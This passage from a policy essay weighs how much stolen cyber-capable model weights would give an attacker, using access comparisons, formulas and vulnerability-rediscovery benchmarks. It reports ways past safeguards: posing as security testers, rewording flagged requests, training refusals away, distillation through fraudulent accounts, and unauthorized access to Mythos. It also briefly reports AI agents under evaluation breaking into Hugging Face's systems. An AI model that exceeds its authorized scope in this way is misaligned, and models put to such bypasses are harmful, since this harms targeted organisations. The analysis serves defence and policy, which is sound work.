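Defenders can still catch the intruder. After entering a network, an attacker usually has to take many further steps, and defenders may need to notice only one of them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Zero Energy results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He advised organisations to monitor their systems continuously, ensure they could isolate compromised ones, and replace passwords with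 passkeys, which are much harder to steal. Switching to passkeys removes the passwords an attacker could steal, roughly as switching to a memory-safe language prevents memory errors.

Defenders can also use the models to look for their own misconfigurations, and Aspen Digital reports that AISI has done this in its own cloud systems at relatively low cost. But each organisation has to correct its own settings and watch its own network, whereas Mozilla can send one fix to every Firefox user. Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new, and thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Organisations with less secure networks would remain exposed to a stolen model even if every software maker fixed its flaws on time.

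## The view that wide access for defenders makes secrecy pointless, and the reply

Organisations that have to correct their own settings and watch their own networks could also use a strong model for that work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Some applicants will be attackers, and the more accounts a developer grants, the more likely it is that an attacker gets one. Critics of restriction doubt that trying to keep such models from attackers justifies limiting defenders' access.

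### The case against secrecy

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He based this mainly on open-weight models, which already helped expert attackers work faster, though he accepted that nobody could just ask one to run a whole attack campaign. He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Anthropic's best on a desktop computer. He argued that tightening the security of government and private systems would then achieve more than export bans and strong guardrails.

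Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models and so has an interest in the question, made a related argument in April. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's results to a whole system, including computing power, training data and the harness. It argues that others can build comparable systems, and that smaller models could produce similar results at lower cost. If attackers can do that anyway, open models narrow the gap by giving defenders the same class of tools.

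The harm that restrictions do to defenders became a public dispute in June 2026, when a US government order restricted two Anthropic models. Fable 5 was a new public model with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5 was the same model without the safety filters, for vetted users. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, since other models could do what had alarmed the government. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that such controls may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money from repairing weak systems.

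Safeguards can also obstruct defenders during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* describes how restrictions on an Anthropic model then blocked Hugging Face's investigation. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which analysed the logs without refusing. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so the stolen passwords in the logs stayed within the company.

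The argument applies to stolen weights in two ways. First, if thousands of defenders can use a model, an adversary can get an account by lying or by borrowing a real user's login, so theft adds little. Second, if those defenders fix the flaws they find, fewer flaws remain for a thief to exploit with the stolen model. Guarding the weights would then cost a lot and protect very little. Uren was writing about access and export rules and did not discuss theft.

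However, "secrecy" can mean either limiting who may use a service or guarding the files it runs on, and a developer can do one without the other. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to any subscriber and still keeps its weights secret. The security leaders who signed the letter had lost access to a service, and Anthropic could have restored it without sharing the weights. Most of the harm the critics describe therefore comes from restricting access. The Hugging Face case is harder to answer because, although a developer can give vetted customers an account with fewer filters, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue, the customer's confidential logs still have to go to the developer's computers.

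### What a copy gives that an account doesn't

Much of the current concern about theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They argued that weights take enormous spending on data, computing and research to produce, and that a thief gets them for a small fraction of the price. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, drew on their work to list the controls that stop working once other people can run the weights themselves. He was writing about published models, but a stolen copy escapes the same controls.

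| | An account on the developer's service | A stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The developer can record and review requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Refusals and safeguards | The model refuses some requests, and the developer can add and update filters | The thief leaves the filters behind and can train the refusals away |
| Volume | The developer can cap and charge for use | The thief's hardware sets the limit |
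| Power to revoke | The developer can close the account | Nobody can recall the copy |
| Secrecy about targets | The user's code and questions pass through the developer's computers | The thief keeps them private |
| Further training | The developer decides what it allows | The thief can retrain the model for attacks |
| Permanence | Access can end at any time, but newer models may follow | The copy lasts as long as the files do, but gets no updates |

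Removing a stolen copy's refusals may take little work. Zhuo and colleagues note that further training on a small set of examples can be enough. A stolen copy could also weaken the safeguards on the original service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, because closed providers monitor their users, which would make the search harder. A stolen copy would be an even closer match to the restricted model. A thief could practise getting past the trained refusals in private, then try the successful methods through an ordinary account, though separate filters on the service might still block them.

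Depending on the adversary, either stolen weights or an account may allow more use of a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. A small criminal gang might do better with an account, since the developer provides the hardware. An adversary can also get around per-account limits by opening many accounts. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Anthropic identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies had used for 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of only about 670 per account. The companies were collecting answers to train their own models. This method, called distillation, lets an adversary imitate a model without stealing its weights.

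The June order cut off some users' access to Mythos but not others'. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version. Late that month the US authorities again allowed limited access to Mythos 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). No order could have switched off a stolen copy. But revocable access is also less dependable for honest users, since ENISA lost a defensive tool through no reported fault of its own.

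Secrecy about targets probably matters most to an intelligence service. If it plans to use a flaw for years, it won't want to show that flaw, or the code it is studying, to the American company that runs the model. Someone who breaks into ordinary companies by well-known methods needs less privacy, and may find an account with that company almost as useful as a copy of the weights. Intelligence services would therefore gain most from having the weights, and they are also among the adversaries best able to steal them.

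### How secrecy can protect a head start

The strongest reply to the critics is that wide access needs time to work, and guarding the weights can provide some of that time. OpenAI's Greg Brockman gives the reasoning in his blog post *The Defender's Window*. He writes that OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities "only to trusted defenders" earlier in 2026 to give them an advantage over attackers. He acknowledges that companies have since published open-weight models only a few months behind, so he urges defenders to move quickly. He advises organisations to apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme before an incident, so that their teams are already approved when they need the model.

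OpenAI and Anthropic both want to approve more users, and neither would need to give the new users a copy of the weights to do so. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter on OpenAI's website, asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. Anthropic said in June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program so that many more organisations could use models of Mythos Preview's class for specific defensive tasks.

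Secrecy and wide access can support each other. If an adversary stole the weights on the day the first defenders got access, the defenders would lose their head start before they had repaired anything. But most software would get no benefit from the head start if only 50 companies could use the model, even if the weights stayed safe.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, set out this condition mathematically. Let T_P be the time that selected defenders take to put protection in place, T_S the time until a well-resourced adversary gets an adequate substitute, and τ (tau) the date on which the developer plans to publish the model. The defenders get an exclusive head start only if:

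T_P < min(T_S, τ)

The adversary has several possible routes to a substitute, including theft, distillation, buying access through an intermediary and waiting for a rival's release. Commey gives each route a constant rate per year, and adds the rates together to get the adversary's total rate, λ (lambda). Defenders deploy protection at a rate μ (mu). If the two times are independent, the probability that defenders finish first is:

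P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and the developer plans to publish the model after a year. The next table compares an adversary who cannot steal the weights with one who also has a theft route that takes six months on average. For the other routes, the first row uses Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, an average wait of slightly over a year, and the second row uses a rate of 3.

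| Adversary's average wait without theft | Chance of a head start if theft is impossible | Chance if theft takes six months on average |
|---|---|---|
| About a year | 64% | 40% |
| Four months | 40% | 29% |

These inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. In this example, preventing theft adds 24 percentage points when the adversary has no other quick route, but only 11 when a substitute arrives within about four months. Faster defence doesn't remove the need for secrecy. If defenders needed three months instead of six, the figures in the first row would rise to 80% and 57%, and preventing theft would still add 23 points.

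Commey's model also partly supports the critics. A developer that restricts an AI model delays defenders outside its programme as well as attackers. At his baseline rates, a well-resourced adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, but an excluded defender has only a 50% chance. If both found the AI model equally useful, publishing it would therefore add more to the defender's expected capability than to the adversary's.

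But publication would also give the model to opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get one. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and finds that each comes out best under some assumptions. He does not conclude that release is better in general. A developer could also help the excluded defenders by giving them accounts instead of giving everyone a permanent copy.

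Giving out more accounts does weaken security somewhat, since there are more logins for attackers to steal and more opportunities for distillation. If the developer needs more data centres to serve the extra users, it may also have to store the weights in more places. The head-start argument therefore depends on how well the developer can control what people do with an account.

### Whether the controls on accounts hold

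Until 2025, in most documented cases of misuse, attackers used language models to help with tasks such as writing phishing messages, translating and researching targets, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The operators got past the model's refusals by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, and they broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and notified affected organisations.

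The refusals failed in that case, but logging and the power to revoke access helped somewhat. If the group had been running stolen weights, Anthropic could not have noticed the activity or closed any accounts. However, the case doesn't show how often monitoring works, because a developer can report only the campaigns it detects.

In a less encouraging criminal case from 2026, a hacker of doubtful skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, according to an OALABS Research report described by Uren. He claimed to be doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. OALABS learned the details from a copy of his working files, which were on a compromised server he was using for attacks.

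Uren explains that honest security work and criminal hacking look the same unless the developer knows the user's intent. This suggests that filters alone can't make an account safe, but it is also a reason to vet customers. A developer that has confirmed who a customer is and which systems the customer may test has some of the context that a filter lacks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a thorough form of vetting, in which the developer or an independent body would check an applicant's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of the people who would use the model. For the riskiest models, users might have to work at secured terminals in controlled facilities.

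Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that only approved staff will use its account. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with details from an earlier data breach to guess where the model was online. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) dates the first access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The group reportedly still had access about two weeks later.

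Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating the report, but did not confirm it. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* reported that the company had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, the controls neither kept the group out nor removed it quickly. But the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks because they might have exposed it. The possibility of being monitored seems to have limited what the intruders did, even though monitoring hadn't caught them. With a copy of the weights, they would not have had this reason to hold back.

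These are individual cases, and nobody has published good evidence on how well vetting works overall. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defensive measures and rated access controls on models "weak". They found that developers had introduced identity checks, but found no measurements of their effect on misuse. The checks may still reduce misuse, but a study would have to compare misuse with and without them, and much of the necessary data is in the developers' logs. By contrast, they rated the evidence for memory-safe languages "strong", because the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Developers who rely on vetting to make wide access safe don't yet have comparable evidence.

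An adversary who can use a restricted model through an account for months without being stopped gains less from stealing the weights. But this is a reason to improve the filters and vetting as well as a reason to doubt the value of guarding the weights. Theft would still let the adversary use the model in private, train it further and keep it permanently, which no flaw in the account system allows.

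An equally capable open-weight model removes the advantage of a stolen copy more completely, because anyone who downloads it has nearly all the freedoms in the right-hand column of the earlier comparison. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls stop working at that point, and Lbath and colleagues conclude that restriction delays the spread of these abilities by only months.

But the open-weight model has to match the stolen one at the task the adversary cares about. The June letter listed the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 among those that could match Fable 5 at writing a proof that a flaw is real, the ability that had caused alarm. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who led the letter, told Axios that, of Anthropic's models, only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks. Kimi's success at the easier task therefore didn't make the Mythos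 weights worthless to a thief.

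## How to work out what a stolen model could still use

The three views disagree partly because they have different software and different stages of repair in mind. A calculation for one target at a time, such as a browser or a firm's servers, makes the disagreement clearer. Start with the list of flaws that a thief would find in that target with the stolen model. The usable share is the fraction of the list that still works:

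usable share = 1 − f × p × a

- f, the overlap, is the share of the thief's findings that defenders also find.
- p is the share of those shared findings that have a working fix.
- a is the share of installations that have the fix.

Suppose the list has 100 flaws, f is 0.8, and p and a are both 0.5. Defenders find 80 of the flaws and fix 40, and the average machine has 20 of the fixes. The thief can still use 80 flaws on that machine: 20 that defenders never found, 40 that they found but didn't fix, and 20 whose fixes aren't installed there.

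### Which quantity each view disputes

Mozilla expects f to approach 1, and for Firefox p and a are also high. People who think repair is the bottleneck can accept a high f for well-studied programs, since their argument is mostly about p and a, but they expect f to be low for old or niche software that defenders haven't scanned. Anthropic is optimistic about the long run but agrees that repair is the bottleneck for now.

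Advocates of wider access argue that giving more defenders good models would raise f. They also argue that attackers will soon have an equally good model anyway. That affects how long the thief's advantage lasts, which the formula doesn't include and which needs a separate estimate. The formula also leaves out weak passwords and careless settings, so it covers only the part of a stolen model's value that comes from software flaws.

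### Why all three must be high

Because the three quantities multiply, defenders can do well at every stage and still leave the thief a large share of usable flaws. If f, p and a are all 0.9, the usable share is 27%. To get it down to 10%, defenders need about 0.97 at every stage. The share of flaws they make unusable also can't exceed the lowest of the three quantities, so if they find only half of the thief's flaws, at least half stay usable however well everyone patches.

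Improving one stage therefore lowers the usable share only slightly if the other two are poor. For example, if p is 0.25 and a is 0.5, doubling f from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share from 94% to 87.5%.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which attackers gather around each open flaw until someone patches it. Let δ be the rate at which defenders discover a given flaw, μ the rate at which they can patch, γ the rate at which new flaws appear, and κ the rate at which the group of attackers grows. In the version where attackers attract more attackers, the expected number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if:

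min(δ, μ − γ) > κ

Both the discovery rate (δ) and the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate (μ) minus the rate at which new flaws appear, have to exceed the attackers' growth rate. If either is too low, a few flaws stay open so long and draw so many attackers that the average has no limit, and raising the other doesn't help. If δ and μ must add up to a fixed total, the best split makes δ equal to the spare capacity. For example, if the total is 20 per week and 10 new flaws appear each week, the best split is a discovery rate of 5 and a patching rate of 15, which leaves a spare capacity of 5.

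In the model, a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of patching. A flaw also counts as closed once the patch is complete, so the model covers f and p but not a.

### How the quantities change with time

Defenders raise f by scanning more software with better models, but it falls if the thief turns to programs they haven't scanned.

A single flaw either has a fix or doesn't, but p for a whole list of flaws depends on how fast new reports arrive. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted dashboard figures showing that 6% of Anthropic's reports had been patched. Anthropic (2026) put the share at 12% on 2 November. The number of unpatched reports tripled over the same period, so p can rise even while the thief has more open flaws to choose from. Some fixes also fail to remove the flaw completely, as did about 7% of the 4,080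 security fixes in a study cited by Lbath and colleagues.

The installed share, *a*, starts near zero on the day a fix is released. In measurements that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, and manual updates took 41 days. An *a* of 0.5 therefore describes a fix that is a month or so old. Across a company's machines, *a* can take more than six months to reach 0.9.

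### Two worked cases

In the first case, a thief looks for flaws in open-source projects whose volunteer maintainers receive AI-generated reports in bulk. The estimate of p comes from 1,871 reports that outside security firms had checked on Anthropic's behalf, of which maintainers had fixed 464. Nobody has measured f or a for these projects, so both are guesses.

The other case is severe flaws in the Windows kernel. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search a December 2025 version of Windows, then tested the findings on the September 2026 version. Microsoft's updates had fixed 48 of the 64 severe flaws the models found. That fraction gives f × p directly, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how many of the flaws Microsoft found but left unfixed.

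| | Volunteer projects, bulk reports | Severe Windows kernel flaws |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 (assumed) | Not measured separately |
| p | 0.25 (464 of 1,871 reports) | Not measured separately |
| f × p | 0.125 | 0.75 (48 of 64 findings) |
| a | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.9 (assumed) |
| Usable share | About 94% | About 32% |

The result for volunteer projects hardly depends on the guesses. Even if defenders found every flaw and every user installed every fix, a p of 0.25 would leave 75% usable. The true p may be lower, because its denominator should include every flaw defenders have found, and many haven't reached a maintainer. By 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after that review. If all the confirmed findings count, p is about 0.08 and, with the original guesses, the usable share is 98%.

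The Windows result depends much more on the assumed value of a. If only half of the machines had the updates, the usable share would be 62.5% instead of 32.5%. The updates also blocked the route to the flaw in six of the remaining severe findings, without repairing the flaw itself. Counting those six as closed lowers the usable share from 32.5% to 24%.

### One open flaw may be enough

A usable share of 32.5% sounds like a clear success for the defenders, but a thief rarely needs the whole list. If each of n flaws has a chance u of remaining usable, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one remains is:

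1 − (1 − u)^n

With ten flaws and u at 0.325, the chance is about 98%. To bring it down to 50%, defenders would have to cut u to about 0.07.

This calculation assumes that any one of the ten flaws would be enough. If the attack needs three particular flaws in sequence, and each has a 32.5% chance of remaining, the chance that all three remain is only about 3%. With the same usable share, an attack can therefore be almost certain to succeed against a target with one layer of protection but probably fail against a target with several.

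The thief also has to pay for the search. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models come to need far more computation each time they run, a thief who wanted to use a stolen model as widely as companies use theirs would spend more on running it than its developer had spent on training it. Finding ten flaws would cost much less. In the Windows test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 24 severe flaws for $4,318 at list prices, or about $180 each. Cost would limit a thief who wanted to search everything, but probably not one with a few targets.

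### Where the assumptions fail

The 98% figure depends on the flaws being fixed independently, but real flaws tend to be fixed or left unfixed together. A Windows update normally contains many fixes, so a machine that installs it gets them all. Suppose 90% of machines have every fix and 10% have none. The chance that at least one of the ten flaws remains is then about 94% on an updated machine and 100% on the others, which averages to 95%. If all ten flaws were in one component and a redesign either removed them all or left them all, the chance would be 32.5%. Treating the flaws as independent therefore overstates the thief's chances. Some grouping is likely in practice, since three of the 12 Windows components that Kim and colleagues tested accounted for 75% of the findings.

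The grouping of similar flaws can also help the thief. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Chinese state attackers began exploiting an unpatched flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing tool, days after Microsoft announced a fix for a similar one. Programmers often repeat the same design in several places, so one flaw may have others like it elsewhere in the code. A thief with a capable model could study each new fix and search for similar flaws, which would add flaws to the list while defenders were removing others.

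Some flaws are also more useful than others. If one of ten flaws is worth as much to an attacker as the other nine together, fixing it leaves 90% of the flaws but only half of their value. Microsoft's repairs favoured the severe flaws. After nine months, 44% of all 248 findings in the Windows test still worked, compared with 16% of the severe ones. A simple count of open flaws would therefore exaggerate what a thief could still do to Windows. But if Sistany is right that teams tend to fix the easy flaws first and leave the ones deep in a system's design, the 94% for volunteer projects understates the value that remains.

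The formula also starts from a fixed list, although programmers keep adding flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* describes the change in the number of undiscovered flaws, U, as:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here η is the rate at which new flaws enter the software, d is the rate at which people discover them, and χ is the rate at which redesigning or retiring systems removes them before anyone notices. If η is zero, searching eventually leaves no flaws to find, but otherwise some can always remain.

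New code tends to push the usable share of the thief's list back up. If 32.5 of 100 flaws remain usable and a new release adds 20 that no defender has looked for, the share rises to about 44%. The worked cases ignore new code and redesigns, so they describe a list at one moment and may be wrong a few months later.

### The second clock

The usable share doesn't show how much theft adds to what the thief could have done anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal" risk for the same comparison when a developer publishes a model's weights. Let s be the share of the still-usable flaws that the thief could find anyway, for instance with an open-weight model. Then:

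share that theft adds = usable share × (1 − s)

The exclusive period is the time when the thief has an ability that others cannot get without theft. It ends when s reaches 1. Suppose s is 0.3 on the day of the theft. Theft then adds about 66% of the list for the volunteer projects and 23% for Windows. If a public model matches the stolen one six months later and no flaws have been fixed since the theft, both figures fall to zero, but attackers can still use 94% of the flaws in the volunteer projects.

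Repairs may well be slower than the spread of the ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Windows repairs took up to nine months, and many probably came late. Kim and colleagues dated 228 fixes that Microsoft released for the same components between January and September, and 171 came out in the last three months. If the repairs of severe findings followed that schedule, only 12 of the 48 existed by the end of June. In that case, a thief who had such a model in December could still have used about 83% of its severe findings six months later, even with a at 0.9. On these figures, most repairs would arrive after the exclusive period had ended. They would protect users from everyone with a comparable model, but too late to reduce much of what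 the theft had added.

Sources disagree about how long the exclusive period lasts. Uren wrote in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap, which would put s near 1 and make theft nearly irrelevant. AISI is more cautious, warning that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made. It describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

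The period can also begin before the public knows that a model exists. In an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, but makes an exception for models that the developer hasn't released. Banerjee is discussing their use in AI research, but the same exception applies to finding flaws. If someone steals a model three months before any defender gets access, the exclusive period is three months longer. Unless the developer is already using the model to search for and report flaws, f is zero during those months for any flaw that only this model can find. The thief can then use all of those flaws, however quickly maintainers write fixes and users install them.

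## Whether defenders find the same flaws a stolen model would find

Once defenders have a model like the stolen one, the overlap f depends on how often two searches of the same software find the same flaws. Nobody has compared the flaws a real thief found with those defenders found, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from records of flaws people found before AI, experiments in which several models search the same code, and maintainers' accounts of receiving the same report twice.

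### Rediscovery before AI

Rediscovery, or a bug collision, happens when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. In 2017, two research groups measured how often this happens and got different answers.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The public still didn't know about more than half of them. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. According to the news site CyberScoop, they put the share found and disclosed at 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

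*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery. Its latest version gives a rate of 12.7% for the whole data set, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The higher figure of 15 to 20% a year predates a revision in October 2017. Herr and Schneier had acknowledged two mistakes in the published paper that July, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017).

Differences between the two data sets probably explain most of the difference in results. RAND studied flaws that skilled exploit writers had found and kept secret, and counted a collision only if someone else made the flaw public. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to software makers, and counted a collision when someone else reported the same flaw. People who report flaws in Chrome or Android often look at the same code at the same time. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products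 came within a month of the original disclosure.

Hanno Böck objects on his blog that RAND's data can't show how often others found the same flaws. The researchers would have needed everybody's secret zero-days to know that, since a second attacker who kept quiet would not appear in the public record. The objection is sound, but it matters less for estimating f, because f counts only the flaws that defenders find, and they usually publish those. RAND's 5.7% is therefore a fair estimate of f for a year in which people on both sides searched by hand. It doesn't show how much higher f gets when both sides use AI.

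### Running the same model again

A thief with stolen weights can run exactly the same model as the defenders, a closer match than any two human researchers. The thief and the defenders may still find different flaws, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. An agent that opens a different file early in its search may then spend hours examining different code.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, measured how much the lists of reported flaws differ on ten small JavaScript applications. They work for Snyk, which sells a rule-based code scanner, and they used that scanner's findings as the reference. Five configurations of Claude models scanned each application five times, and the scanner did the same, for a total of 300 scans. When a model found a reference flaw, it usually found it every time, with 134 of 158 such findings (85%) appearing in all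 five scans. Reports that matched nothing in the reference were much less stable. Of 161 such reports, 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 in all five.

Recurrence across scans proves little about whether a reported flaw is real, as two examples from the test show. In one application, all 25 model scans reported an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The flaw was probably real, and Snyk's scanner had missed it. In another application, all 25 scans reported the same type of flaw, but this was a false alarm because the function printed the query without running it.

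The 85% would probably also be lower on real software, because the applications were small and a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw even if it pointed to the wrong line.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 configurations, each a model plus the tool that runs it, on a program that companies use to pass requests to language models. The program's flaws weren't public at the time. Each configuration scanned the program twice. Of the flaws that at least one scan found, the share that both scans found ranged from 35% to 83% across configurations.

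If each scan finds 100 flaws, a value of 0.35 means the two lists share about 52 flaws, and 0.83 means they share about 91. So if the defenders and the thief each scan this program once with the same model and harness, f would be between about 0.5 and 0.9.

### Searching with a different model

Many defenders won't have access to the stolen model and will have to search with a weaker one. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how many flaws from an existing list such models can find. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI flaw-finding, and used 95 published flaws that its system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, searched for each flaw four times. The researchers gave them the right files but did not tell them what was wrong. A stronger model then compared the reports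 with the known flaws and accepted a match only if the cause, the route to the flaw and the harm all agreed.

GPT-5.6 Luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95 over its four passes, and the weakest model found 38. When the models first prepared a short briefing on the code, the ten together found 84. There were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none found.

The flaws that different models miss therefore overlap only partly. One pass from each of the four best models would find about 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four passes from Luna alone. Mixing models is also cheaper. Twelve passes divided among three of the cheapest models found 70 flaws for $66, while Luna's four passes cost $128.

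The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and encryption libraries. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a flaw in JavaScript is often visible in the file that contains it, while in C it may depend on what many other parts of the program have done.

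These results probably overstate what the cheap models can do. Someone had already picked out the files that contained the flaws, and the flaws were public, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a smaller test on six flaws that public records link to Claude Mythos Preview. The flaws were in C code from OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video library FFmpeg. They gave three models the right files and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, and came across a third while looking for a different flaw in the same file. The model they call Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. The models usually settled too early on other suspicious code in the file and missed the flaw the developers had fixed.

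The test was harder on the models than it looks. The technical name listed for "Claude Opus 4.7" belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, and the version of Kimi K2 dates from July 2025. Each search could last at most 15 minutes. Anthropic also had reason to publicise its most impressive finds, so these six are probably harder to find than a typical flaw on Mythos Preview's list. Still, the test shows that in early 2026 a defender with a good public model could not count on finding the same flaws quickly, even when looking in the right file.

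Galea Curmi and Wilde found much more agreement between models. Their 24 configurations found 265 confirmed security flaws, and only 38 (14%) were found by just one model. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 found the most, with 160 over its two scans. The program they scanned is written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so the high agreement fits the pattern in HoF-Bench. The number of scans also matters, because 48 scans of the same code give a second model many chances to find almost any flaw.

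### Seven models in the Windows kernel

The Windows test by Kim and colleagues, one of the worked cases for the usable share, was harder. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the agents could study only the finished program. Each agent had a disassembler, which translates machine code into a more readable form, and a debugger, which shows what happens inside the system when it crashes. The agents had no internet access and no hints about where to look.

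Each of the seven models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel, averaging about a day on each. A finding counted only if the agent supplied an input that crashed a fresh copy of Windows. An AI judge then removed duplicates within each model's list, and people corrected some of its decisions. Kim and colleagues tried the same inputs again after nine months of updates.

| Model | Flaws found in the December 2025 version | Still worked in September 2026 |
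|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 248 | 110 |

The totals count a flaw once for each model that found it. The 110 findings that still worked cover 70 distinct flaws, only 16 of which were found by more than one model.

The overlap is larger when counted by findings instead of flaws, and that count is closer to what f measures, which is how much of one searcher's list the others also have. If 54 of the 70 flaws had a single finder, the other 56 findings must belong to the 16 shared flaws, or about 3.5 models per shared flaw. (This assumes that the final grouping didn't merge two findings by the same model.) So 23% of the flaws had more than one finder, but 51% of the findings were also on some other model's list.

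The models often missed flaws in code they had read. For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had looked at the same function (a named block of code) by the same stage of its search and never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models had read the function early on, but only GLM 5.3 reported the flaw, after about ten times as much work. Defenders therefore can't assume that code is safe just because a capable model has read it.

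Repeated searches by one model also found different flaws. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol several more times on all 12 components, with various analysis tools and a smaller budget. Among runs with the same disassembler, the number of flaws found changed little, with the highest and lowest counts differing by at most 21% of the average. But the extra runs found 76 still-working flaws that the main experiment had missed, and 58 of these appeared in only one run. The change of tools may explain some of the variation in which flaws the runs found.

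### How the Windows figures fit together

Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in the same components during those nine months, and the seven models had found only 58 of them (25%). But Microsoft had fixed 48 of the models' 64 severe findings (75%). The percentages differ because the first is a share of all the flaws Microsoft fixed, while the second is a share of the severe flaws the models found.

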